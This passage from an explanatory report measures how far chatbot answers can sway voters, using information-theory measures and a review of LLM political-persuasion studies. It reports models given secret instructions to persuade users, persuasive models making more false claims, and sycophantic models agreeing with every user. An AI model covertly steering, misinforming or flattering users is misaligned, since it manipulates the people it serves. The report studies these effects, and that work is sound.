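Now suppose that one chooser can set each of the million answers separately, and that an observer can see how each person voted. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the leans of the answers and V₁ to Vₙ the votes. The information that the votes carry about the leans is:

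I(A₁…Aₙ; V₁…Vₙ) = H(V₁…Vₙ) − H(V₁…Vₙ | A₁…Aₙ)

Each voter decides without consulting the others, so the last term is the sum of the separate uncertainties H(Vᵢ | Aᵢ). The term before it is at most the sum of the H(Vᵢ), and it equals that sum if the chooser picks each lean by a separate coin toss. The total capacity is therefore a million times 0.0002886, or about 289 bits. In principle, the chooser could use the ballots as a very noisy channel and hide a short sentence in them without changing the expected result.

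A shared choice carries far less. If every reader gets the same lean S, the votes can't reveal more about S than there was to find out:

I(S; V₁…Vₙ) ≤ H(S) ≤ 1 bit

An observer can learn practically all of the one bit in S from the tally alone. That bit changes the expected tally for A by 20,000 votes, from 490,000 to 510,000. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(1,000,000 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 500 votes. The two expected tallies are therefore 40 standard deviations apart, and an observer who guesses S from the winning side will almost never be wrong.

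A chooser with finer control could decide how many of the answers lean toward A. If K of them do, the expected tally is 490,000 + 0.02K, which can fall anywhere between 490,000 and 510,000, and the standard deviation is still about 500. Suppose the chooser spreads its targets evenly over that range and the observer sees only the tally:

Entropy of the tally ≈ log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits

Entropy of the chance variation ≈ log₂ (500 × √(2πe)) ≈ log₂ 2,066 ≈ 11.0 bits

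The difference is about 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten targets. Choosing the targets better would add at most about 0.1 bits.

Finally, suppose each instance tosses a coin to decide which way to lean. Each reader then votes for A with probability ½ × 0.51 + ½ × 0.49 = 50%. The tally has a mean of 500,000 and a standard deviation of 500, just as it would if every answer had been neutral. The random leans account for only 100 of the 250,000 units of variance in the tally. The tally therefore carries ½ log₂(250,000/249,900), or about 0.00029 bits, of information about the leans, while the individual ballots together still carry 289 bits.

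| How the leans arise | What the observer sees | Information | Effect on A's expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance sets one answer | That reader's ballot | 0.00029 bits | 0.02 |
| One chooser sets each answer separately | Every ballot | 289 bits | Anything up to 20,000 |
| One chooser sets a single lean for everyone | The tally | 1 bit | 20,000 |
| One chooser decides how many answers lean toward A | The tally | 3.3 bits | Anything up to 20,000 |
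| Each instance tosses a coin | The tally | 0.00029 bits | None |

### When capacities add

Capacities add up only if someone chooses each input separately and someone records each outcome separately. A deployed chatbot probably meets neither condition. No one chooses each of its answers in light of all the others, and a secret ballot hides the separate outcomes. Multiplying the capacity of one conversation by the number of users therefore gives a figure that doesn't correspond to anything anyone can do.

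Unlike flows of matter, flows of information do not add. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, explain the consequence by comparison with a river. A scientist can find out where the water goes by adding a little dye and looking for it downstream, but injecting a little random noise into a system and looking for it elsewhere doesn't reveal how much information flowed before the disturbance.

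The number of bits also doesn't track the size of an effect. With 10,000 readers instead of a million, a shared choice would move 200 votes, against a standard deviation of 50, and the tally would carry about 0.9 bits of information about that choice. With a million readers, the effect is a hundred times larger, but the information rises only to 1 bit, its maximum. The effect on the referendum is better measured in votes, which is what performative power gives when multiplied by the number of readers.

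However, one respectable measure does give the shared choice 289 bits. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, define the strength of a causal link by imagining it cut. The receiving end then gets a random input, drawn with the same overall frequencies as before but independent of the real one. The link's strength is the relative entropy between the original probabilities and those after the cut, which measures in bits how different they are. For a single link with no other causes, this equals mutual information.

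When one cause has many effects, its total influence can exceed the information it holds. In an example called "broadcasting", a source holds the result of a fair coin toss and n receivers copy it. The source exerts n bits of influence, although it holds only one, because strengths add over receivers. By the same rule, a shared choice between two equally likely leans has a strength of 0.00029 bits for each reader and 289 bits for a million readers.

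The two figures are compatible. Of the 289 bits, 1 measures what the votes reveal about the shared choice. The other 288 measure how far the votes depend on one another, since they all shift in the same direction but would be independent if the links were cut. This dependence is a real feature of a widely used model, and the 1-bit figure leaves it out. But 289 bits is also the capacity of a million separately chosen answers, so a report that gives the number without its definition could be describing either one shared choice or a million separate ones.

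Individual strengths can also add up to less than the joint strength. Janzing and his co-authors describe an encoder that copies one bit onto an odd number of wires, and a decoder that outputs the majority value. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each wire has a strength of zero, yet together they have a strength of 1 bit. The referendum result is similar. When A leads by 20,000 votes, removing any one reader's ballot doesn't change the winner, but the ballots together decide who wins.

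So it would be a mistake to treat strengths as shares of the credit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that Janzing and colleagues never intended them to measure contribution.

### The reader as a link in a chain

Many effects of a model depend on a sequence of events: the model writes something, the reader comes to believe something, and then she acts. Call these X, Y and Z. If X affects Z only through Y, and nothing else connects them, they form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality is the theorem that a signal passed along such a chain cannot carry more information about its source at a later link than at an earlier one:

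I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split the information that Y and Z together carry about X:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. Therefore I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The last term is never negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; Y).

Suppose an app gives yes-or-no advice, with each answer equally common. A reader misunderstands the advice 10% of the time and acts against her understanding of it 20% of the time. Her understanding carries 0.53 bits about the advice, and her action carries 0.28 bits about her understanding. Her action matches the advice 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so it carries 0.17 bits about the advice, less than either step alone.

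The inequality limits the information that passes through people but not the consequences, so it doesn't show that influence fades along the way. Suppose a mayor asks a model whether a dam will hold and will evacuate the town if the model says no. The answer carries at most one bit, so the evacuation carries at most one bit about the answer, even if it moves 100,000 people at great expense. If the model had instead written ten pages about the dam, the mayor would have received thousands of bits, but the decision whether to evacuate would still have carried at most one bit about those pages, and the consequences would have been the same.

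The inequality also requires that the chain have no side routes. If the chain runs only through the patient's belief, the inequality doesn't apply to the health app that both recommends a vaccination and books the appointment, because the booking is a side route. It also doesn't apply if the advice and the action have a common cause.

### Readers who react in opposite ways

Advice can affect every voter and still show no connection with how people vote. Suppose half of voters trust the model and always vote the way its answer leans, while the other half distrust it and always vote the opposite way. The answers lean each way equally often, regardless of who is asking. Half of the voters then choose candidate A whichever way the answers lean, so the mutual information between answer and vote is zero. Even a randomised experiment would find no average effect.

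Yet someone who knows whether a voter trusts the model can predict her vote perfectly from the answer she received:

I(answer; vote) = 0 bits

I(answer; vote | trust) = 1 bit

Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. Its output is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Here the inputs are the answer (1 if it leans toward A) and the reader's attitude (1 for distrust), and the output is the vote (1 for A). Janzing and colleagues use this pattern to rule out the average causal effect, the difference between the average outcomes of two treatments, as a general measure of causal strength.

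In this extreme case, the effects on voters cancel when added with their signs, but not when their absolute values are added. An experiment could detect these effects by first asking people whether they trust the model. Real voters wouldn't follow such a neat rule, but a milder version could plausibly occur, for example after news reports that a model is biased.

### When the reader's intention shapes the answer

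Conversely, records of conversations can suggest an influence that doesn't exist. A voter who has already decided on A may ask why A is the better option, get an answer that leans toward A, and then vote for A. Her intention shaped both the prompt and the vote. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which X and Y are both copies of Z. They match perfectly, but forcing X to take a different value doesn't change Y.

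A second kind of voter, whom we can call suggestible, makes the problem harder. Like the decided voter, she at first intends to choose A and words her question so that the answer leans toward A. But she votes whichever way the answer leans, and would have chosen B if it had leaned toward B. Over many such voters, half intending A and half intending B, the records would be identical to those of the decided voters, because intention, answer and vote always match in both groups.

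Three measures handle these voters differently. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced, asks how much the past of one process helps to predict the next state of another, beyond what the other's own past already reveals:

Transfer entropy from X to Y = I(past of X; present of Y | past of Y)

The persuasion study by Goodall and colleagues made a similar comparison by predicting a listener's words with and without the persuader's. For a vote, the answer is part of X's past and the voter's intention is part of Y's past. If the researcher has recorded the intention, transfer entropy is zero for both the decided voter and the suggestible one, which is correct only for the decided voter. If nobody recorded the intention, transfer entropy is 1 bit for both.

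Schreiber notes that a researcher can also condition on a common cause if it is known. In data from a sleeping patient with a breathing disorder, transfer entropy indicated a stronger flow from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but he acknowledges that both might be responding to some external trigger. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) classifies transfer entropy as a measure of observed correlation rather than direct effect.

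Ay and Polani's measure, interventional information flow, is mutual information computed after an experimenter sets the cause from outside, as empowerment also requires:

I(X → Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | do(x)) log₂ [ P(y | do(x)) / Σ P(x′) P(y | do(x′)) ]

The first sum runs over all x and y, the sum in the denominator runs over all x′, and do(x) means an experimenter forces X to be x. Forcing the answer to lean toward B doesn't change the decided voter's vote, so the flow is zero. For the suggestible voter, the answer determines the vote, and the flow is 1 bit.

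An analyst can also calculate the flow while holding a third variable fixed by intervention. This is necessary for the voters who react in opposite ways, because the flow from answer to vote is zero until their trust is fixed. But it gives the wrong result for the suggestible voter. Fixing her intention also fixes her question, so the answer cannot vary and the flow drops to zero. Janzing and colleagues criticise the measure on these grounds.

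Their own measure, causal strength, cuts the link between answer and vote. They explain the idea with a vaccine that works less well in older people, who are also keener to get it. Cutting the link from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. For a chatbot, it would mean shuffling the answers so that each voter reads one written for somebody else:

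Strength = average of log₂ [ P(vote | answer, intention) / P(vote | shuffled answer, intention) ]

Shuffling makes no difference to decided voters, but it would flip about half of the suggestible ones. Applied to all three groups, the definitions give these results in bits, where "background" means intention for the first two groups and trust for the third:

| Measure | Decided voters | Suggestible voters | Half trusting, half distrusting |
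|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, background unrecorded | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Transfer entropy, background recorded | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Information flow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information flow, background held fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal strength | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only causal strength matches the ordinary judgement that the answers influenced the suggestible and the divided voters but not the decided ones. However, it's debatable whether the bit in the last column belongs to the answers, because the vote depends jointly on the answer and on trust. *Information Flows?* (2015) makes a related objection to transfer entropy, that the measure attributes to one source an influence that nobody can localise to that source.

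Measuring causal strength also requires a lot of knowledge. Janzing and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects more than one of the variables under study, but a voter's unspoken intention is such a variable. The researcher must also know how a suggestible voter would react to an answer that contradicts her intention. The records contain no such case, however long they are, but an experiment that randomises the answers can show how she would react.

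Causal strength has another drawback as a measure of reach. If a model always leans toward A, shuffling the answers makes no difference, so causal strength is zero, just as effective empowerment is. Janzing and his co-authors deliberately base their measure on mutual information instead of capacity because they want to measure the influence a cause actually has, not the influence it could have. They worry that capacity gives weight to inputs that rarely or never occur. They don't claim that their measure suits every purpose.

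Theorists have not settled on one definition of causal information flow. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, has since proposed a different one. For a study of a chatbot's users, the choice of definition probably matters less than whether somebody varied the chatbot's answers at random.

### Conversations that go back and forth

In a longer conversation, the reader's messages affect the model's answers, and the answers affect what she writes next. The engineer Hans Marko began studying this kind of two-way exchange in the 1960s. He wanted to describe human dialogue mathematically and tried out his measures on the behaviour of two monkeys. In a pattern he called "dictator", one monkey acted less predictably and had more influence than the other.

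James Massey built on Marko's work in 1990 to define directed information. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the model's messages, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on the reader's replies. The directed information from model to reader over n rounds is:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over i from 1 to n

Each term is the information that the model's messages so far carry about the reader's next reply, beyond what her own earlier messages reveal. Ordinary mutual information also includes the model's later messages, which may only echo her. The online notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) distinguishes Massey's directed information from Schreiber's transfer entropy. Transfer entropy covers one step and uses a limited stretch of the past, so it stays constant in a steady process, while directed information adds up the steps and grows with the length of the exchange.

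Massey also showed that mutual information splits exactly into two directions:

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = information from model to reader + information from reader to model

The directed information from reader to model counts only replies that the reader wrote before each of the model's messages. Tsur and colleagues illustrate the split between the two directions with two sequences, one of which repeats the other a step later. A completely sycophantic chatbot would repeat its reader in this way. Suppose a reader gives a fresh yes-or-no opinion in each of ten rounds, and the model agrees with each opinion in the next round. The model's messages and hers share 9 bits of mutual information, because the model never repeats the tenth opinion. All 9 bits are directed information from reader to model, and the directed information from model to reader is zero.

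Tsur and colleagues show exactly how far observation misleads in such a case. They compare the probabilities of the reader's replies given the messages an observer saw the model write with the probabilities if an experimenter had dictated those same messages. The average gap between the two, measured as relative entropy, equals the information from reader to model. For the sycophantic chatbot, the gap is 9 bits. The more strongly users steer a model's answers, the less an observer can learn from a log about how the answers affect the users.

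This result assumes that the messages include every common cause, but people rarely write down everything they have in mind. The notebook's author is reluctant to treat directed information or transfer entropy as a formal account of causality, because they seem to "ignore all the issues about confounding". The author adds that a paper by Maxim Raginsky casts doubt on this objection. Raginsky found a condition under which a researcher can calculate a causal effect from records alone. It requires background variables, perhaps a voter's age and past votes, that the answers cannot have changed. Once the researcher takes these into account, seeing a given answer must predict the vote exactly as well as imposing that answer would. It is doubtful that any chatbot's logs contain enough background information for this.

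Directed information also shares a weakness with transfer entropy, because both condition on the reader's whole past. Ay and Polani imagine two processes that start in opposite states, 0 and 1, and copy each other at every step, so each alternates between 0 and 1. Their records would be the same if neither process affected the other and each alternated on its own. Transfer entropy is zero in both cases, while interventional information flow is 1 bit when the processes copy each other and zero when they don't.

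Janzing and colleagues show that the problem remains even when the copying is imperfect and the records could, in principle, distinguish the two cases. If each process miscopies the other 10% of the time, their formulas give a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits and a causal strength of 0.53. At an error rate of 1%, transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits while causal strength rises to 0.92. By transfer entropy, a model and a reader would seem to influence each other less as they echoed each other more accurately.

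### Capacity over things nobody wants

Feedback also gets in the way of the data processing inequality. A person pursuing a goal chooses each action in light of what has happened so far, so goal, actions and events no longer form a simple chain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace the ordinary inequality with one based on directed information, and prove that the following quantities never decrease from left to right:

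Floor from attainment ≤ information that events reveal about her goal ≤ directed information from her actions to events ≤ her empowerment

The lower bound on a person's empowerment rises with her ability to attain the goals she might have. If she could reliably attain whichever goal she had, events would reveal which one she was pursuing, so her empowerment must be at least as large as the information needed to identify that goal. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that she can attain any of these goals.

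An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose the wrong interface. The proof uses an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One interface gives her seven switches, and with each move she can flip one of them or do nothing. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches don't affect any of her goals. Another interface allows only 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.7 bits, but lets her achieve whichever goal she chooses.

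Information also doesn't measure whether an action has the intended result. For example, a person with two possible goals succeeds 90% of the time, and events provide 0.9 bits of information about which one she is pursuing. If somebody rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, events still provide 0.9 bits, but she never succeeds.

The same is true of the referendum. Suppose every answer backfired, so that a lean toward A left each reader with a 51% chance of voting for B. Each conversation would still have a capacity of 0.00029 bits, and a shared choice would still carry 1 bit, but A would get 20,000 fewer votes if the provider made its model lean toward A than if it made the model lean toward B.

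## How far conversations move people, and whether in the same direction

The referendum example assumes that reversing the lean of an answer moves each voter by two percentage points. Experiments with real people have produced figures from about one point to more than 20. The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the model was told to persuade and whether people would have had the conversation without a researcher paying them.

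Many experiments ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. An average change of ten points on such a scale doesn't mean that ten in every hundred readers will vote differently. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees, so her vote probably won't change, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 may well switch sides.

### Models with instructions to persuade

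*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still collected their fee.

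Three leading models of early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, moved people's views by about 9 to 12 points compared with the control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

A single written message can produce much of the effect of a conversation. In the experiments in *Science*, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports smaller shifts, of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no clear advantage for conversation or tailored arguments over one generic message. The *Science* experiments were unusually large, so they could detect a difference that smaller ones would miss.

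The most useful comparison for studying a provider's shared choices is between two versions of GPT-4o. They are thought to be the same size but had different post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves once it has learned to predict text. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computation to train a model adds only about 1.6 points.

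Giving the models personal information about each participant added 0.4 points, far less than the doubling in the invented case of statistics and personal stories. But a model can also adapt to what a person writes during the conversation, so the models without personal information were not giving everyone the same arguments.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that this doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. But the errors make the influence harder to classify as informing or manipulating, since one conversation may contain dozens of true claims and several false ones.

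Choices between well-known candidates seem harder to change than views on issues. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes similar effects before elections in Canada and Poland, and adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

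The same researchers ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. Voters are less likely to have settled views on a ballot measure than on a presidential race, so the ballot measure is probably a better guide to the referendum example.

### The cost of reaching a voter

A persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore estimated what it costs to persuade a voter, including the cost of getting her attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people saw them. (Vargiu and Nai, in contrast, describe the effects in Lin and colleagues' experiment as larger than those of the average political advertisement.)

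Chen and colleagues then used simulations to estimate the cost per persuaded voter, which was $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaigning. According to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), the upper figure for chatbots is $75 in the version published in 2026. Ordinary campaigning, though more expensive, was much easier to scale up.

At these prices, winning 20,000 votes would cost a campaign about $1 million to $1.5 million through chatbots, if enough voters were willing to talk to them, and $2 million by ordinary means. The estimates don't apply to a provider, which already has users and so doesn't have to recruit strangers as a campaign does. It could slant its chatbot's answers with a few lines of instructions. Its main difficulty is that most users may never ask about the referendum.

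The number of people a model reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than human experts who had prepared and had incentives to do well. But the paper cautions that the number of people who see a piece of digital content usually varies much more than its effect on each of them.

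### Models that answer questions without trying to persuade

Most chatbots aren't instructed to persuade anyone, so the results so far may be a poor guide to their everyday influence. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people mostly ask for information. They first asked 31 models questions from a national election survey to find which had extreme positions on which topics. Then 1,500 people each answered four policy questions. For each question, the researchers randomly decided whether to show a chat box connected to a model with an extreme position on that topic.

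Participants requested information in two-thirds of their messages. They asked for the chatbot's own position in only 3.5% and debated with it in 14.6%. They were still about 5 percentage points more likely to choose the model's answer when they had the chat box. Unlike a change on a 0–100 scale, this effect translates directly into votes, at five extra choices per hundred readers. The effect was 7 points for immigration and 8 for police.

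Participants had to spend at least three minutes on a question with the chat box, but typically spent about 16 seconds without it. Some of the 5 points may therefore come from thinking longer or learning basic facts rather than from the model's lean. Comparing two chatbots that lean opposite ways would settle this and match the referendum example more closely. Aldahoul and colleagues also chose models with extreme positions, so the average chatbot may have a smaller effect.

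In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used off-the-shelf models, giving them little more than a request to act as a discussion partner. Their 4,088 US participants discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while a control group talked about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the rules for chatbots.

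The researchers chose these proposals because earlier deliberative polls had covered them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts. Organisers survey the participants before and after. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting changes in opinion as a standard for acceptable influence, because they come from hearing arguments from several sides.

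On average, the models moved people in directions similar to those in the deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. About 44% of participants who discussed a proposal said the chatbot had changed their views. Participants' ratings of a US political proposal changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure ignores direction, so random differences between a person's two ratings inflate it. The net effects were modest compared with those of models instructed to persuade.

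A match with deliberative polls is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models changed minds in the same way deliberation does. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model might sometimes be right to move people in the opposite direction from a poll.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing influence under everyday conditions. 3,160 registered voters from three US states spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study, which had web search, voice and a phone app. Over the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary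 version. At the end, some people from the ordinary group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers measured how far views moved in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. They also worked out how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. The hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point toward the side the chatbot argued for, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

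The one-point estimate happens to equal the assumed difference between a neutral and a slanted answer in the referendum example. However, its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. For a million users, that range means anything from 16,000 votes in the wrong direction to 37,000 in the intended one. Although 2,566 people completed the final survey, the results are consistent with both no effect and an effect large enough to decide a close referendum.

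The chatbot had few chances to persuade people, because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% of those people never encountered the subject. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

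Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. After adjusting for people who never received the hidden arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect either. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as those with the fewest openings, but they didn't change their minds more.

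In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to present it favourably. These conversations moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The instructions may also have been too restrained, and a provider that argued more forcefully or trained its model to persuade might achieve more than the main experiment did.

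But it would be easier to catch. Participants who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them. They used it about as much as the others during the study, but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that people who suspect bias are also harder to persuade, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation offers some protection. A voter may not notice one slightly slanted answer, but these results make it less likely that a provider could keep pushing hard without losing trust.

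### From the laboratory to a campaign

Few real-life conversations concern politics, whereas everyone assigned to talk about a referendum in an experiment does so. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

These are percentages of conversations, so they understate how many users a slanted answer could reach. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have about one on elections every 20 weeks if election questions were spread evenly across users, though they probably aren't, since some people ask often and many never do.

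The people who do ask may also respond differently from experimental subjects. Velez and colleagues expect them to be more politically engaged and therefore harder to persuade. This is plausible, but Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that participants interested in politics were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may also be unusually undecided, and so easier to persuade. To find out which matters more, a researcher would need to study people who chose to ask and randomly vary the answers the chatbot gives them.

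*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment is also limited because it reveals the effect of assigning someone to a chatbot, but not the effect of the conversation that follows. Aldahoul and colleagues found that each additional question to the chatbot was associated with about 1.2 points more agreement. The number of questions wasn't randomly assigned, so asking more may have increased agreement, or people who were already open to changing their minds may have asked more.

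Voters in a campaign also hear from parties, newspapers, friends and perhaps other chatbots. A chatbot's slanted answer may have no net effect if it replaces a newspaper article with the same slant. If it replaces an article with the opposite slant, the effect could be larger than in an experiment, because most experiments compare a persuasive conversation with no political information.

The persuasive effect of a conversation fades, falling by roughly two-thirds within a month in both the *Science* and the *Nature* experiments. In the field experiment, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for a conversation about basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. Fading could explain the difference, but the researchers caution against treating these figures as causal, because participants' own behaviour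 determined which group they were in.

People's stated opinions may not predict what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults to test whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required visiting a separate website and entering a name and email address. Participants the models tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those who discussed a neutral subject, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. They also donated slightly more to the organisation behind the petition.

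Changes in opinion didn't predict changes in behaviour. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But instructing models to provide information did well at changing opinions and was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures.

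Part of the explanation may be that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. The second effect is like getting supporters to turn out in an election, which the referendum example excludes because everyone votes. In a real referendum, a model could gain votes for option A without changing anyone's opinion, and an experiment that only measured opinions wouldn't detect it. But signing a petition is easier than going to a polling station, and researchers paid these participants to have the conversation.

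### How similar the answers are

A million small effects can decide a referendum only if most of them favor the same side. For that to happen, the model must at least give similar answers each time. When Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their survey questions with the models' randomness set to its minimum, the answers were almost identical, with a median agreement score above 0.95 (1 means perfect agreement).

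Chatbots normally run with more randomness than that. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews experiments with higher randomness settings. In one, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values and morals 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures. Other researchers had models write college admission essays, which resembled one another in wording and content even when the prompts described different applicants. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and writing an essay differs from making a political recommendation, but a model's lean seems unlikely to average out through random variation alone.

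It is less clear whether different companies' models push in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the six models they tested changed people's views, though participants did notice differences in style and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities. But only about 43 people discussed each of the twelve topics with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

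Aldahoul and colleagues found large differences between models' positions. Among the eight models they examined in detail, Mistral's was the most conservative on gun control, Llama on abortion, DeepSeek on government spending and Grok on climate. The same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one issue and close to strong Republicans on another. But they got these positions by telling each model to pretend to be a voter and choose an option in a single word. A model that picks the pro-gun-rights option when forced to choose may still give a balanced answer to someone who asks about gun laws.

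If models lean in different directions on an issue, their net effect depends on their market shares. Suppose 80% of the million voters use a model that leans toward A, and 20% use one that leans toward B. Compared with neutral answers, A gains 8,000 expected votes from the first group and loses 2,000 from the second, for a net gain of 6,000. A model that looks moderate overall may still lean strongly on the one issue in the referendum, so its average politics are a poor guide to its effect on the vote.

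There is some evidence that users become more alike. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays. The polished texts were more uniform in complexity, and the writers' politics, personality, gender and age were harder to predict from them. In experiments on creativity, people who had help from ChatGPT produced more detailed ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike.

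People can write in similar ways and still hold different beliefs. Two people who disagree about a referendum can both ask a chatbot to improve their letters to a newspaper and end up with the same style but opposite conclusions. In the review's more relevant experiment, people wrote about social media with the help of a model designed to favour or criticise it. They tended to adopt the model's stance in their writing, and their own opinions moved in the same direction. Sourati and colleagues wrote an opinion article, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked the effects of long-term use.

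### Answers that follow the reader

A model can also behave consistently and still push people in opposite directions. A sycophantic model, such as GPT-4o after its 2025 update, will tend to tell supporters of A that they are right and tell supporters of B the same. The choice shared across its conversations is a tendency to agree with the user rather than to favor one side.

Suppose half of the million voters start with a 55% chance of choosing A and half with a 45% chance, and each answer moves its reader by one percentage point:

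| Answers | Voters who favour A | Voters who favour B | A's expected votes | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55% | 45% | 500,000 | 10 points |
| All lean toward A | 56% | 46% | 510,000 | 10 points |
| Each agrees with its reader | 56% | 44% | 500,000 | 12 points |
| Each argues against its reader | 54% | 46% | 500,000 | 8 points |

In this example, sycophantic answers move the two groups further apart but leave the expected result unchanged. The effects cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size. If 60% of voters favoured A, a model that agreed with everyone would add 2,000 expected votes for A, so sycophancy tends to help whichever side is already ahead.

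The field experiment on basic income resembles the last row, because the chatbot argued against each participant's own view. Velez and colleagues counted every shift toward the chatbot's side as positive, but many of those shifts would have cancelled out in a tally of votes for basic income.

The best evidence that ordinary answers make people's views diverge comes from Hewitt and colleagues, but it is weak. The standard deviation of participants' views rose by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. They suggest, but didn't test, sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may be more inclined to agree with people than a fellow citizen with opposing views would be. The increase was not significantly larger than in the control group, which had only talked about travel (p = 0.07).

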